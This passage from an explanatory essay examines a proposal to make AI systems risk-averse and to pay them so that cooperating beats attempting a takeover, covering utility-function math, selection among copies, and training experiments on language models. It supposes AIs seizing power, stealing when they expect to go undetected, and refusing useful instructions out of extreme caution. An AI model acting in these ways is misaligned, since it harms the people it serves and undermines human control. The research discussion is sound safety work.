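Paying one copy is enough if every copy cares as much about money that goes to other copies as about its own. If each cares only about its own, people must pay every copy. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying them all, since the amounts are small.

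This utility function has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that an AI's willingness to take a given gamble doesn't depend on how rich it is. Under the logarithmic preferences that selection favours when luck is shared, that willingness rises with wealth. In Kelly's even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, an AI with logarithmic preferences would stake a fifth of its wealth, which is $20 if it has $100 and $200,000 if it has $1 million. An AI with the proposed utility function would stake about $20 in both cases.

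The proposed AI would even turn down gambles that are almost certain to pay off in total. Suppose 100 copies each choose between a sure $40 and a separate coin toss for $100 or nothing, and each cares about the total. The coin tosses would yield $5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $500, and less than the sure $4,000 only about 2% of the time. With most kinds of risk aversion, the copies would accept the gambles as a group. But under constant absolute risk aversion, the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add together. One coin toss is worth about $38, so 100 of them are worth about $3,800, and the copies should take the sure $4,000.

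Thornley and MacAskill see this as an advantage, because an AI can't reason its way out of caution by considering its many copies. They also point out that an AI this reluctant to invest could hardly build up enough wealth to take over gradually. But the same caution would be a serious handicap if wealth determined how many copies ran. Selection favours bold choices when luck is separate, so lineages that took good independent gambles would soon outgrow the cautious ones. Developers who want cautious AI systems would therefore have to keep choosing them, even when bolder systems earned more.

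### Does the training carry over to high stakes?

Training an AI by giving it real chances to take over the world would be unsafe, so developers would have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution extends to enormous ones. Kristina Zhang, Thornley and others tested this with imaginary prizes. They trained a small language model on gambles of up to $100, then offered it choices with astronomically large prizes. The model chose the safe option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after training with the most successful methods.

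Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach four models a general disposition to avoid risk instead of answers to particular questions. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained the models to respond as though they were always given that description. Statements about what the character is like worked better than rules for particular situations.

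To check whether the models had learned more than a question format, Dhoot and colleagues hid choices inside longer tasks or replaced numbers with words such as "likely". In these tests, the best-trained versions of two Qwen models chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for versions trained on sample answers. For two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down good bets whenever the choice was close.

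As a side effect, the training made all four models express a stronger preference for immediate rewards. This could make it harder to delay paying AIs for work, such as safety research, until people can evaluate it. If the $393 payment came five years later, it would have to be about $633 at a discount rate of 10% a year, or about $1,460 at 30%.

Success on 70% or even 95% of test questions may also be less reassuring than it sounds when there are many copies. Copies of the same model tend to answer the same question in the same way, so if the training fails in a particular situation, it may fail for every copy that faces it. The danger would then itself be an aggregate risk. If each copy failed independently, some would still cooperate in every situation and might help to stop the others.

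### Objections to the proposal

Payments can't deter an AI that is more confident of winning than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and expect their method to work mainly on earlier, less powerful systems, which could then help people make later ones safe. Even with the earlier systems, people's promises must be believable, so they suggest starting with real payments during training and building a public record of keeping promises.

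Extreme caution can also cause trouble. An AI with the proposed utility function would give up an almost certain fortune of any size to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of losing $2,000. If it were equally cautious about human welfare, a tiny risk of disaster might lead it to refuse a useful instruction or do something much worse. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against giving this kind of risk aversion to an AI that aims to maximize welfare. They think it fits better with an AI that follows instructions within set limits.

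Making an AI too risk-averse creates a different danger. Such an AI might steal $10 if it were 99% sure of getting away with it, instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. Thornley and MacAskill argue that developers can aim for a wide range of acceptable levels of risk aversion, since even the AI that needs $1,000 a day would be affordable if its work were valuable enough. But the tests so far involve only imaginary money, and a model's answers about imaginary takeovers may not predict what it would do with a real opportunity.
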